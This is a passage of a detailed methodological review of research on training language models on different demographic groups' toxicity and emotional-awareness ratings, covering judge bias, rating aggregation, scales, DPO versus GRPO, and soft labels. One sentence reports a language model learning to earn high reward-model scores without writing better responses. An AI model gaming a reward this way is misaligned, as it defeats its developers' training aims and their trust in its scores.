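Ali and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings were slightly more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the same was true of White raters' ratings compared with Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. The emotional awareness results are puzzling because conservatives and Black raters had rated the responses they saw as more emotionally aware than liberals and White raters had. A language model did all the scoring of the trained models, so it is unclear whether people in any of these groups would notice the differences.

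### The experiment

The team started from seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Such models still write a lot of offensive text, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

For each comparison, the team used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, so that the larger group's model wouldn't benefit from more data. Black raters gave only 690 scores for emotional awareness, so the White raters' model must have been trained on less than a fifth of the 3,740 scores available. The team trained one copy of each model on each group's ratings, using DPO and keeping all five points of the rating scale.

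They compared political and ethnic groups on emotional awareness, and men and women on toxicity, because the survey had found those differences. This left out some useful comparisons. Black and White raters' toxicity scores had similar averages but could still have produced different models. Men and women gave almost identical scores for emotional awareness, so training on those scores would have shown how far apart two models end up when the survey finds no difference between the groups.

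The trained models answered test prompts, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored the answers. It scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

Each comparison therefore gave seven differences, one per model. The team combined them with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

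- $\theta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' versions of model $i$.
- $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty in that difference.
- $\tau^2$ is how much the true difference varies from one model to another. When it is large, all seven models count about equally. When it is zero, the most precisely measured models dominate.

These are the combined results, with approximate intervals that follow from the estimates and p-values:

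| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-trained minus conservative-trained | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 | 0.010 |
| White-trained minus Black-trained | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Female-trained minus male-trained | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 | 0.002 |

### How large the differences are

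A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o mini classified about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware. A drop of 0.035 in average toxicity could mean that most responses were slightly less toxic or that a few were much less toxic.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, and the gap between the female-trained and male-trained models is about a seventh of that effect. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps are 59% and 55% of that increase. These percentages are high partly because the increase was small.

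Ali and colleagues report the gap between the two versions of each model, but not how much each version changed during training. The models trained on Black raters' ratings may have gained less emotional awareness than those trained on White raters' ratings, or they may have gained none.

### How much could be chance

The team describes the effects as consistent across the seven models. That is good evidence that the differences don't depend on one model's quirks, but we can infer little from it about whether other raters would have produced them. All seven models trained on Black raters' scores learned from the same set of at most 690 scores. If that set happened to include some unusual judgments, all seven models would have learned from them, and the meta-analysis would have counted the results as seven agreeing findings.

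The paper doesn't report a control for chance differences between sets of raters. One such control would be to split the White raters into random halves many times, train a model on each half, and measure the gap between the two models each time. If that gap were often 0.04, the 0.046 gap between White-trained and Black-trained models would mean very little. Gaps of that size between random halves seem quite possible, because there are only a few hundred scores per group and raters within each group disagreed a lot.

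The p-values are also probably too small, because this kind of meta-analysis tends to underestimate uncertainty when it combines only a few results. A standard adjustment for having seven models, which uses a t-distribution instead of a normal one, raises them to about 0.04 for politics and 0.02 for the other two. All three would still be significant, although the political result would be borderline, as it was in the survey.

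Equal numbers of ratings did not make the groups alike in other ways. If most of the Black raters lived in the United States, while the White raters were split between the United States and Germany, comparing the two groups would partly mean comparing Americans with Germans. It could also mean comparing languages if the training data kept the German translations that German raters had read.

One group's ratings probably didn't damage the models' general abilities more than another's. Such damage could have made their answers less coherent and therefore less considerate. The team also gave every model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Averaged over the seven models, the White-trained versions scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the Black-trained ones, the liberal-trained versions 0.1 points lower than the conservative-trained ones,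 and the female-trained versions 0.8 points higher than the male-trained ones.

Before any training on ratings, two of the seven models scored 23.6% and 24.8% on the same test, which is no better than guessing among four options. All seven are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A current model that rarely writes anything toxic would have little room to improve, so the gap between versions trained on women's and men's ratings would probably be smaller. But a more capable model might pick up subtler differences in what groups prefer.

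### Why more generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Models trained on ratings from Black raters or from conservatives were less emotionally aware, even though both groups gave the higher scores for emotional awareness in the survey.

In all three comparisons, ratings from the group that judged the responses more strictly produced the model with the better score. Women saw more toxicity than men did, and their ratings produced less toxic models. Liberals and White raters saw less emotional awareness, and their ratings produced more emotionally aware models. A rater who gives high scores for emotional awareness thinks well of the existing responses, but doesn't necessarily want more emotional awareness than other people do.

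But it is hard to see how strictness alone would have this effect. If the team formed preference pairs by comparing scores from the same group, a uniform difference in strictness mostly cancels out. Even if they used a fixed cut-off, accepting every response with a high enough score, strictness would make little difference. Suppose the quality of the responses follows a bell curve. A strict group accepts the best 40% and a generous group accepts the best 49%:

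| | Strict group | Generous group |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of accepted responses | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Average quality of rejected responses | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Difference | 1.61 | 1.60 |

(The units are standard deviations from the average response, and each figure is rounded separately.) The responses the strict group accepts are better on average than those the other group accepts, but so are the ones it rejects. DPO learns from the difference between accepted and rejected responses, which is almost the same for both groups.

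Another possible explanation is that Black raters and conservatives were less consistent about which responses were emotionally aware, which would have made their ratings harder for a model to learn from. Ali and colleagues report agreement within groups only for toxicity, where Black raters agreed with one another more than White raters did, so there is no direct evidence for or against this explanation.

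There is some indirect evidence against the idea that the Black-trained and conservative-trained models learned the same thing as their counterparts, only less thoroughly. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings also made the models less toxic, by about 0.146, so a model that learned less from the ratings should have stayed more toxic. If both effects shrank in proportion, the Black-trained and conservative-trained models would have been more toxic than their counterparts by 0.08 or 0.09. A gap that size would probably have been detected, since the margin of error for toxicity in the comparison between women and men was only about 0.02. Yet the team found no significant difference in toxicity between the White-trained and Black-trained models (p = 0.880) or between the liberal-trained and conservative-trained ones (p = 0.500).

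The female-trained and male-trained models also did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.860), but this result is less informative. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, so we would expect a toxicity gap of 0.035 to come with an awareness gap of only about 0.01, which the experiment was too imprecise to detect.

The groups may also have preferred different responses. If conservatives found the imitations of a Republican voter considerate, models trained on their ratings may have learned an opinionated style that GPT-4o mini did not rate as emotionally aware. The results for Black raters have no equally obvious explanation.

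Ali and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. They explain all the differences between models by saying that "demographic groups differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality". "Fundamentally" is too strong for groups whose average opinions differed by a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. The explanation also doesn't predict which group's model should score higher. Supporting it would require evidence that the groups ranked the same responses differently.

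### The model that did the scoring

The results depend on how well GPT-4o mini recognises toxicity and emotional awareness. To check this, two human experts scored 50 randomly chosen responses, and their average agreement with GPT-4o mini was 85%.

With only 50 responses checked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. The experiments produced more than 100 trained models, so the experts saw fewer than one response per model on average. They could not have noticed if GPT-4o mini was more accurate for models trained on White raters' scores than for models trained on Black raters' scores. The paper also doesn't explain what counted as agreement on toxicity, where the scores were decimals, or how many of the 50 responses were emotionally aware. If only 10 were, a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 80% of the time.

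Random errors would not have created a difference between the models. If GPT-4o mini misjudged emotional awareness 15% of the time, regardless of whose ratings the model was trained on, a true gap of 0.07 would have been measured as 0.049. It would be more serious if its errors favoured one group's model.

For toxicity, the instructions told GPT-4o mini to act as a "fairness and safety researcher" and gave it a definition close to the survey's. They included the model's response but not the user's message, while the survey's raters saw both. An answer such as "because nobody taught them any better" looks harmless by itself, but not when the user has asked why the women of some country are so stupid.

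### Whose ratings LLM judges match

Several studies have compared language models' ratings with those of different groups of people. Most found that the models' ratings were closer to White raters' than to Black raters', and few found that they were consistently closer to men's or to women's.

In the most relevant study, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), Alipour, Sen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on five datasets of offensive or hateful posts, with about 219,000 human ratings. They calculated the correlation between the model's ratings of the posts and each group's average ratings. In all five datasets, the correlation was 0.05 to 0.25 lower for Black raters than for White raters. No other difference between groups was consistent across the datasets.

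The larger gaps are partly due to the number of raters in each group. In POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's dataset of Reddit comments, each comment had about nine raters, typically seven White and one or two Black. An average over seven people contains less noise than an average over one or two, so any judge will match it better. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 with Black raters and 0.67 with White raters. If raters in each group agreed with one another about as much as POPQUORN's raters did overall, having as many Black raters as White raters would by itself raise the correlation of 0.42 to about 0.57.

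Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual ratings, which avoids this problem, and found a much smaller gap. With other factors held fixed, the odds that a language model exactly matched a Black rater's rating were 0.89 times the odds that it matched a White rater's. If the model matched 60% of White raters' labels, it would match about 57% of Black raters' labels.

Other factors predicted whether model and rater agreed far better than demographics did. A regression with only sex, ethnicity and the dataset explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement (measured by pseudo-R²). Adding how difficult the post was, how strict the rater was compared with others, how typical the rater was of their group, and the rating itself raised this to 21.3%. With these factors included, the gap in agreement between Black and White raters grew slightly. Holding strictness fixed is awkward, though,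 because if Black raters are stricter on average, a fair judge would have to reflect that.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, also compared GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings with those of individual raters. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, the models' ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' scores than from White raters'. For the politeness of emails, the difference was 0.14 to 0.15 points. They found no significant effect of sex and describe the racial effects as small.

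*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the same two tasks and found that all nine gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. It compared the models' ratings with group averages, so the number of raters could again have exaggerated the gap.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) compared 23 open models with groups of raters on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. For each question, the study compared the probabilities a model gave the five possible answers with how each group's raters had divided among them. Models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which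 is like moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the rating scale. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of raters. The models matched college-educated raters best, and matched men and women equally well.

These studies are less independent than they look because three of them use the same offensiveness ratings, from POPQUORN. Only about 34 of the 262 people who gave those ratings were Black. The best support from other raters comes from the other four datasets that Alipour and colleagues used.

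*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and two other models on four sets of ratings and found that the group the models agreed with more changed from one set to the next. The models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters about toxic social media posts. The largest demographic differences were only a few percentage points. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with a rater far better than that rater's demographics did.

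The conflict over toxic posts may come from combining all non-White raters into one group. Alipour and colleagues used the same source of posts and found that GPT-4o mini matched Asian raters (a correlation of 0.65) almost as well as White raters (0.66), but matched Black raters much less well (0.41). Combining Asian and Black raters would hide this difference. In addition, Brown and colleagues asked the models about toxicity, while the human raters had judged whether the posts were hate speech.

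Some evidence suggests a similar tendency outside offensive language. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people to judge what is legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers were closer to those of people who were White, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings initial.

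On balance, GPT-4o mini probably matches White raters modestly better than Black raters on offensive text. None of these studies measured emotional awareness. They also didn't compare the models with conservatives and liberals, so they can't show whether GPT-4o mini favoured the liberal-trained models.

### What a leaning judge could do to the results

Suppose White raters would call 60% of the White-trained model's responses emotionally aware and 50% of the Black-trained model's, and Black raters would give the opposite percentages. Neither model would be better overall. But a judge that applied White raters' standards to three quarters of the responses and Black raters' standards to the rest would call 57.5% of the White-trained model's responses aware and 52.5% of the Black-trained model's. This gap of 5 percentage points (0.05) is about as large as the one Ali and colleagues found.

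A judge that followed White raters' standards 55% of the time would produce a gap of only 0.01. The evidence on offensive text suggests that GPT-4o mini's racial lean is closer to this, so it could explain part of the difference between models trained on White raters' ratings and those trained on Black raters' ratings, but probably not all of it. The lean might be stronger for emotional awareness, where people agree less about what the term means.

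Judge bias is less of a concern for the comparison between men and women, because LLM judges showed little or no consistent lean towards either sex. The toxicity result is also in the direction expected from the stricter group.

Telling the judge whose standards to use would not solve the problem. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as a Black person, the models matched Black raters less well than with no such instruction. The models appear to have followed a stereotype of who takes offence. Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Asking the models to answer as women raised their scores by 0.039, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. Sun and colleagues found that naming a group improved the match in some cases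 and worsened it in others.

### The missing test

Finding out what the models learned would require people from each group to judge both groups' models. Raters could read two answers to the same prompt, one from the model trained on White raters' ratings and one from the model trained on Black raters' ratings, and choose the more emotionally aware answer without knowing which model produced it.

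The possible results would have quite different meanings:

| White raters choose | Black raters choose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| White-trained model | Black-trained model | The groups want different things, and each model learned its own group's preferences |
| White-trained model | White-trained model | White raters' scores happened to provide better training data |
| Neither more often | Neither more often | GPT-4o mini responded to something people don't notice or value |

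The test could be fairly small. If each group chose its own model's answer 55% of the time, about 390 choices from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That would take about 80 people per group making five choices each, or somewhat more, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. For comparison, the original survey had 138 Black raters.

Ali and colleagues did not run this test. The two closest studies used classifiers, which are simpler models that sort text into categories. In both, researchers trained classifiers on one group's labels and tested them on several groups' labels.

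### Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten people. Women rated these comments slightly less toxic than men did. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture.

If a classifier learns its group's standards, the female-trained ones should be best at finding the comments that women considered toxic. They had no real advantage. This is the share of toxic comments that each kind of classifier detected:

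| | Comments toxic to women | Comments toxic to men |
|---|---|---|
| Female-trained classifiers | 43% | 47% |
| Male-trained classifiers | 42% | 46% |

Classifiers trained on men's ratings and those trained on women's both matched men's labels better than women's. They recognised harmless comments about equally well for both sexes, but missed more of the comments that women considered toxic. Binns and colleagues interpret the mismatch as unfair to women because the classifiers would wrongly flag comments that women found acceptable, but their figures point to missed toxic comments instead.

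The way the researchers built the labels may explain much of this. For each comment, they randomly drew ten ratings, allowing repeats, from the women who had rated it, and did the same for men. Only 29% of the raters were women and 56% were men, so a comment's ten "female" ratings often came from two or three people, and one unusual woman could decide the label. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494). Noisy labels are harder for any classifier to predict, whichever group's ratings it was trained on.

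The classifiers were also very simple. They counted words and two-word phrases, and the words most strongly associated with toxicity were largely the same for both sexes. A modern language model could learn subtler differences, but the study shows that a model trained on women's ratings does not necessarily represent women better.

### Classifiers trained to predict what is fair

*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues, 2024) studied judgments about fairness in content moderation. Raters saw pairs of similar comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as one about women and one about Catholics, and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and leave the other. The researchers combined answers from 1,000 new raters with an older dataset and trained separate classifiers on the answers of each sex, race, age group and political affiliation.

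They then tested every classifier on every group's answers. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on "unfair" and "not unfair" cases, where guessing gives 50%:

| Answers to predict | Classifier trained on that group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White people's | 66.5% | 58.1% |
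| Non-White people's | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Those of people under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Those of people aged 38 or over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Democrats' | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Republicans' | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

Only the answers of White people and of people under 38 were clearly easier to predict with a classifier trained on their own group. Both of these classifiers also predicted the other group's answers better than the classifier trained on that group did, so they may simply have been better overall. The one trained on White raters probably had more training data, since the data included about 1,590 White raters and 1,010 non-White raters. The number of raters doesn't explain the age result, because only about 440 were under 38.

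Most of the older data recorded only what people thought the average American would say, so the classifiers did not learn what people themselves considered fair. Because Democrats and Republicans were guessing at the same thing, it is less surprising that their classifiers were interchangeable.

Agis Lerner and colleagues also had their nine group-trained classifiers vote on each answer. For eight of the nine groups, the vote predicted people's answers significantly better than a single classifier trained on everyone's data. The researchers suggest that giving each group an equal vote helps represent smaller groups. However, a vote among several classifiers often beats a single classifier even when all of them were trained on the same people's data. Comparing this vote with one among nine classifiers trained on random groups of raters would show how much of the improvement came from demographics.

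The classifiers' accuracy on all raters' answers differed significantly depending on the sex, race and age of the people whose ratings they were trained on. But a difference between two models is not evidence that each one reflects its own group's preferences. This also applies to the models that Ali and colleagues trained. Training on White raters' scores may have produced a model that White raters would prefer, one that everyone would prefer, or one that only GPT-4o mini would score higher.

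## How rating scales, vote counting and training method keep or erase a group's judgment

Most developers pool everyone's ratings instead of training a separate model for each group, and how they combine the ratings determines how much of a small group's judgment reaches the model. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Black raters made up 12.6% of the sample, and each response had about three raters. If three raters are drawn at random, 33% of responses ($1 - 0.874^3$) have at least one Black rater, and only 4% have two or more. A Black rater is therefore usually the only Black person rating a response, and can't win a vote unless a rater from another group agrees.

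### Five ways to combine three scores

Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined under five rules. To see what each rule does, suppose every Black rater strongly agreed that every response was toxic (a 5) and every other rater strongly disagreed (a 1).

| Rule | How it works | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Keep every score as a separate label | 12.6% of labels are 5 |
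| One random rating | Keep one rater's score per response | 12.6% of labels are 5 |
| Average | Take the mean and round it to the nearest option | 29% of labels are 2, and 4% are 4 or 5 |
| Majority vote | Take the most common score, breaking ties at random | 4% of labels are 5 |
| Full consensus | Drop every response on which raters differed | 0.3% of the remaining labels are 5 |

When three raters' scores are averaged and rounded, one rater who disagrees with the other two can change the label, but only by scoring at least two points away from them. If two raters give a 2 and the third gives a 3, the mean is 2.33 and the label is still 2.

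Real groups differ far less than in this example, so the person a vote overrules is often just someone with an unusual opinion. But a post's label still depends on which raters happen to see it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different raters. If most of the first panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the second doesn't, the posts get opposite labels, and a model is trained on contradictory labels even though no individual rater contradicted themselves.

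Tie-breaking can also affect which responses win. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, which used three responses per prompt, participants accepted the responses in position B slightly more often than those in position A (220 times against 212). But when the researchers picked one winner per prompt, A won 57 prompts and B won 36. First place was tied in 44 of the 107 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule probably produced much of A's lead. Responses in position C won only 14 prompts, although a majority had accepted them in 73.

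### What the five rules did to toxicity

These are the average changes in toxicity compared with the untrained models, as scored by GPT-4o mini. The label counts are calculated from the study's totals.

| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

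Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters may be "an essential safety signal" and that inclusive methods make models safer. The results don't establish either conclusion, mainly because the rules for combining ratings also differ in how much information they leave for training.

The comparison with full consensus is the least informative because almost any method would do badly with the little data this rule leaves. Raters differed on about 85% of responses, so the rule kept only about 15%. A preference pair needs two kept responses to the same prompt. If responses were kept independently of one another, only about 2% of possible pairs would remain.

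Keeping all ratings, by contrast, gives three times as many labels as majority vote. It may also give up to nine times as many pairs, since each of three scores for one response can be compared with each of three for another. More pairs usually mean more training steps, which move a model further from its starting point. Ali and colleagues do not describe a version of the experiment with equal numbers of pairs.

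Averaging and majority vote make a fairer comparison, because both produce one label per response. Averaging still reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote, and it worked about as well as keeping all ratings. The number of labels therefore can't fully explain the difference.

But averaging would probably do better even if all the raters had the same values and differed only through inattention, because it cancels out some of the noise. If the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 found among both women and men fairly measures the reliability of a single toxicity rating, one rating would correlate at about 0.62 with the mean score of a very large panel, and the mean of three ratings would correlate at about 0.80 (slightly less after rounding).

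Majority vote works poorly when three raters choose among five options. If they picked at random, all three would choose different options 48% of the time, and the rule would then take one of their scores at random. Real raters agree more often than that, but some responses had only two raters, so any disagreement was a tie. Majority vote therefore sometimes amounted to picking one rating at random, which may be why the two rules had such similar results.

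The experiment is also a poor test of whether a rule protects demographic minorities. It used only toxicity ratings, and Black and White raters gave nearly the same ratings on average. The only clear difference was between men and women, and there were about as many of each, so neither group could routinely outvote the other.

Lower toxicity does not show that a model follows minority raters' judgments more closely. Keeping all ratings and keeping one random rating both give Black raters 12.6% of the labels on average, but keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by two thirds more. A direct test would be to leave some Black raters' scores out of training and check how often each trained model favours the responses those raters preferred.

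### Is the disagreement more than noise?

Other studies offer better evidence that raters often disagree for real reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Among pairs of raters who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. The highlights of raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of raters who chose the same label.

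This suggests that they read the post the same way but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Some might also have drawn it elsewhere on another day. HateXplain doesn't record the raters' demographics, so nobody can check whether groups draw the line differently.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, held the amount of data fixed, which the toxicity experiment did not. They trained models to recognise 10,000 small images that many people had labelled, and measured how well each model predicted the spread of people's answers. Training on the majority label scored 0.73 (lower is better), and training on the proportion of people who chose each label scored 0.51. The disagreement contained useful information, but disagreement over whether a blurry picture shows a cat or a dog doesn't reflect different values.

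Their results also suggest an easy improvement to the random rule, which is to draw a new rater's label for every pass through the data. This scored 0.50, as good as using the proportions, while keeping the same label for 50 passes at a time scored a worse 0.67. If Ali and colleagues drew one rating per response at the start and kept it throughout, as their description suggests, their study may understate how well random selection can work.

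### Five, three or two answer options

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues started with all the toxicity ratings and varied the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale. It fell by 0.225 with a three-point scale, which merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and by 0.198 with a binary scale, which also dropped the neutral ratings. The reduction with the five-point scale was 22% larger than with the binary one.

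The five-point scale's advantage over the three-point scale is less certain. Ali and colleagues say the five-point scale was "marginally" better, but they report a p-value of 0.0140, almost the same as the 0.0141 for the much larger gap between the five-point and two-point scales. One of the figures is probably a misprint. If both comparisons had the same margin of error, the smaller gap would have a p-value of about 0.34.

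Coarser scales also leave fewer usable pairs. If raters chose all five options equally often and independently, two scores would differ 80% of the time. Merging them into three options lowers this to 64%. The binary scale lowers it to 32%, because the two raters must have taken opposite sides. By this rough estimate, the binary scale achieved 82% of the five-point scale's effect with 40% of the pairs, so the loss looks fairly modest.

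The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a survey offered only two options. All the raters answered on the five-point scale, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converting the answers afterwards may not preserve their meaning. On a real yes-or-no form, people who ticked "neutral" would have to choose a side. The conversion instead removed them from the data, so a group whose members were often unsure would have lost more of its influence.

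A finer scale is not always more faithful to a group's judgment, because it also records whether a person habitually chooses the ends of the scale. When the two scores in a pair come from different people, that habit can decide which score is higher. Merging the options removes this effect, but it also removes some information about how strongly people feel.

### DPO against GRPO

In the third experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, using either DPO or GRPO, to compare the two methods. The table also includes models trained on only one of the two qualities for comparison.

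| Training | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO reduced toxicity eight times as much as GRPO and raised emotional awareness about three times as much.

For toxicity, the team reversed the GRPO rewards it used for emotional awareness, so they ran from 1 for "strongly disagree" through 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0 for "strongly agree". GRPO rescales the rewards in each batch, which can erase how strongly raters felt. If raters strongly disagree that three responses are toxic and strongly agree that a fourth is, the rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. If they disagree less strongly about the first three and are neutral about the fourth, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, but the rescaled values are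 the same.

Ali and colleagues define the reward by a human rating but don't explain how a new response gets one. Under GRPO, the model writes new responses during training that nobody has rated, so a developer would normally need a reward model to score them. If they had attached an existing rating to the prompt, every response to that prompt would have received the same reward, and subtracting the average would have left the model nothing to learn from.

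Some evidence suggests that GRPO hardly changed the models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, four of the seven GRPO models scored the same as before training, and the other three moved by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Models trained with DPO on the same two qualities moved by 0.9 points on average, some up and some down. The experiment may therefore have compared DPO with a GRPO run that used too few steps, too small a learning rate or a faulty reward.

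The result probably doesn't generalize to GRPO as other developers use it, because it came from one setup on small models, and GRPO depends heavily on the quality of the reward and on how much the responses in a batch differ. The experiment also can't show which method better preserves a group's judgment, since the team compared the methods only on ratings from all the raters together.

### Toxicity and emotional awareness move together

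Training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity 60% as much as training on toxicity itself. Training on toxicity achieved 82% of the gain in emotional awareness that came from training on it directly. The three DPO methods did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

The most likely reason is that the starting models wrote a lot of hostile text, which raters scored poorly on both toxicity and emotional awareness. Any training that teaches such a model to give considerate answers will also make it less toxic. GPT-4o mini may also have given polite responses good scores on both, which would exaggerate the link.

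The link is far from perfect. Training on both sets of ratings reduced toxicity by only 0.159, significantly less than training on toxicity alone, even though the combined data had twice as many ratings. Some pairs probably conflicted. For example, the violent revenge fantasy from the survey could be the accepted response in a pair about emotional awareness and the rejected one in a pair about toxicity.

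The overall link between emotional awareness and toxicity also may not hold for differences between groups, since the group-specific models that differed in emotional awareness did not detectably differ in toxicity.

### Soft labels

All five rules treat a label as a single score. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts such "hard" labels with "soft" ones, which record how the raters divided. If two of three raters prefer response 1, the soft label is 0.67 rather than 1. With $q$ for this share and $d$ for the difference in reward between the two responses, the training loss for the pair becomes:

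$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, so the model learns that about two thirds of people prefer response 1. With a hard label, $q$ is 1, so training keeps increasing $d$. The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses from three separate votes, so keeping every rater's vote on a pair is already a form of soft labelling.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or language models had compared the same responses. Training on majority labels sometimes made the reward models more accurate at picking the preferred response, but tended to make their probabilities less trustworthy. When the researchers used the reward models to train a language model, the reward model trained on majority labels soon failed because the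 language model learned to earn high rewards without writing better responses.

Soft labels still can't distinguish a pair of responses on which everybody is nearly indifferent from one that splits people into two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by having the reward model predict a mean and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the means and spreads leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

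They solve this by also asking whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose 98% of judgements put one response above the low bar and 2% put it above the high bar, while for another response the figures are 60% and 40%. If opinions follow a bell curve, both responses have a mean halfway between the bars, but the second has about eight times the spread. In their experiments, other AI models answered these questions rather than people. The five-point ratings in the survey by Ali and colleagues already contain this kind of information, and turning them into pairs discards it.

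### Predicting each rater separately

A soft label records that one rater in three disagreed, but not which one. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept each rater's judgments separate by giving a classifier one output per rater. The outputs share one underlying language model, so each benefits from posts its own rater didn't label. The researchers trained the classifier on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. For a new post, the classifier predicts all 18 raters' labels and takes the majority.

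This predicted the actual majority label slightly better than a classifier trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed posts and false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3. Training a completely separate classifier for each rater was worse, at 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts. The predicted votes were also a better guide to where people would disagree.

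Training a separate output for each rater requires many ratings from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, this method beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. When the data included only raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, each person rated five responses, so a separate output per rater would have almost no training data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters raters who tend to agree, but that requires enough raters to have labeled the same items to see who agrees with whom.

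Muhumuza and colleagues found that predicting each rater's labels separately doesn't guarantee that a classifier preserves minority views. They trained three versions of the same classifier on HateXplain, using majority labels, soft labels or a separate output for each of 106 raters. On posts that had divided the raters, the three versions matched a dissenting rater's label in 29%, 31% and 31% of cases, respectively. The version with separate outputs averaged all 106 predictions, which can erase minority views just as a vote does.

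That version was also the least accurate on disputed posts (55%, against 58% for the version trained on majority labels). The measure presumably took the majority's label as correct, and so counted agreeing with a dissenter as an error, but Muhumuza and colleagues treat the lower accuracy as a failure. When the version was wrong about a post on the border between offensive and hateful, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label version. This is an advantage, because a moderator could use low confidence to decide which posts need a human decision.

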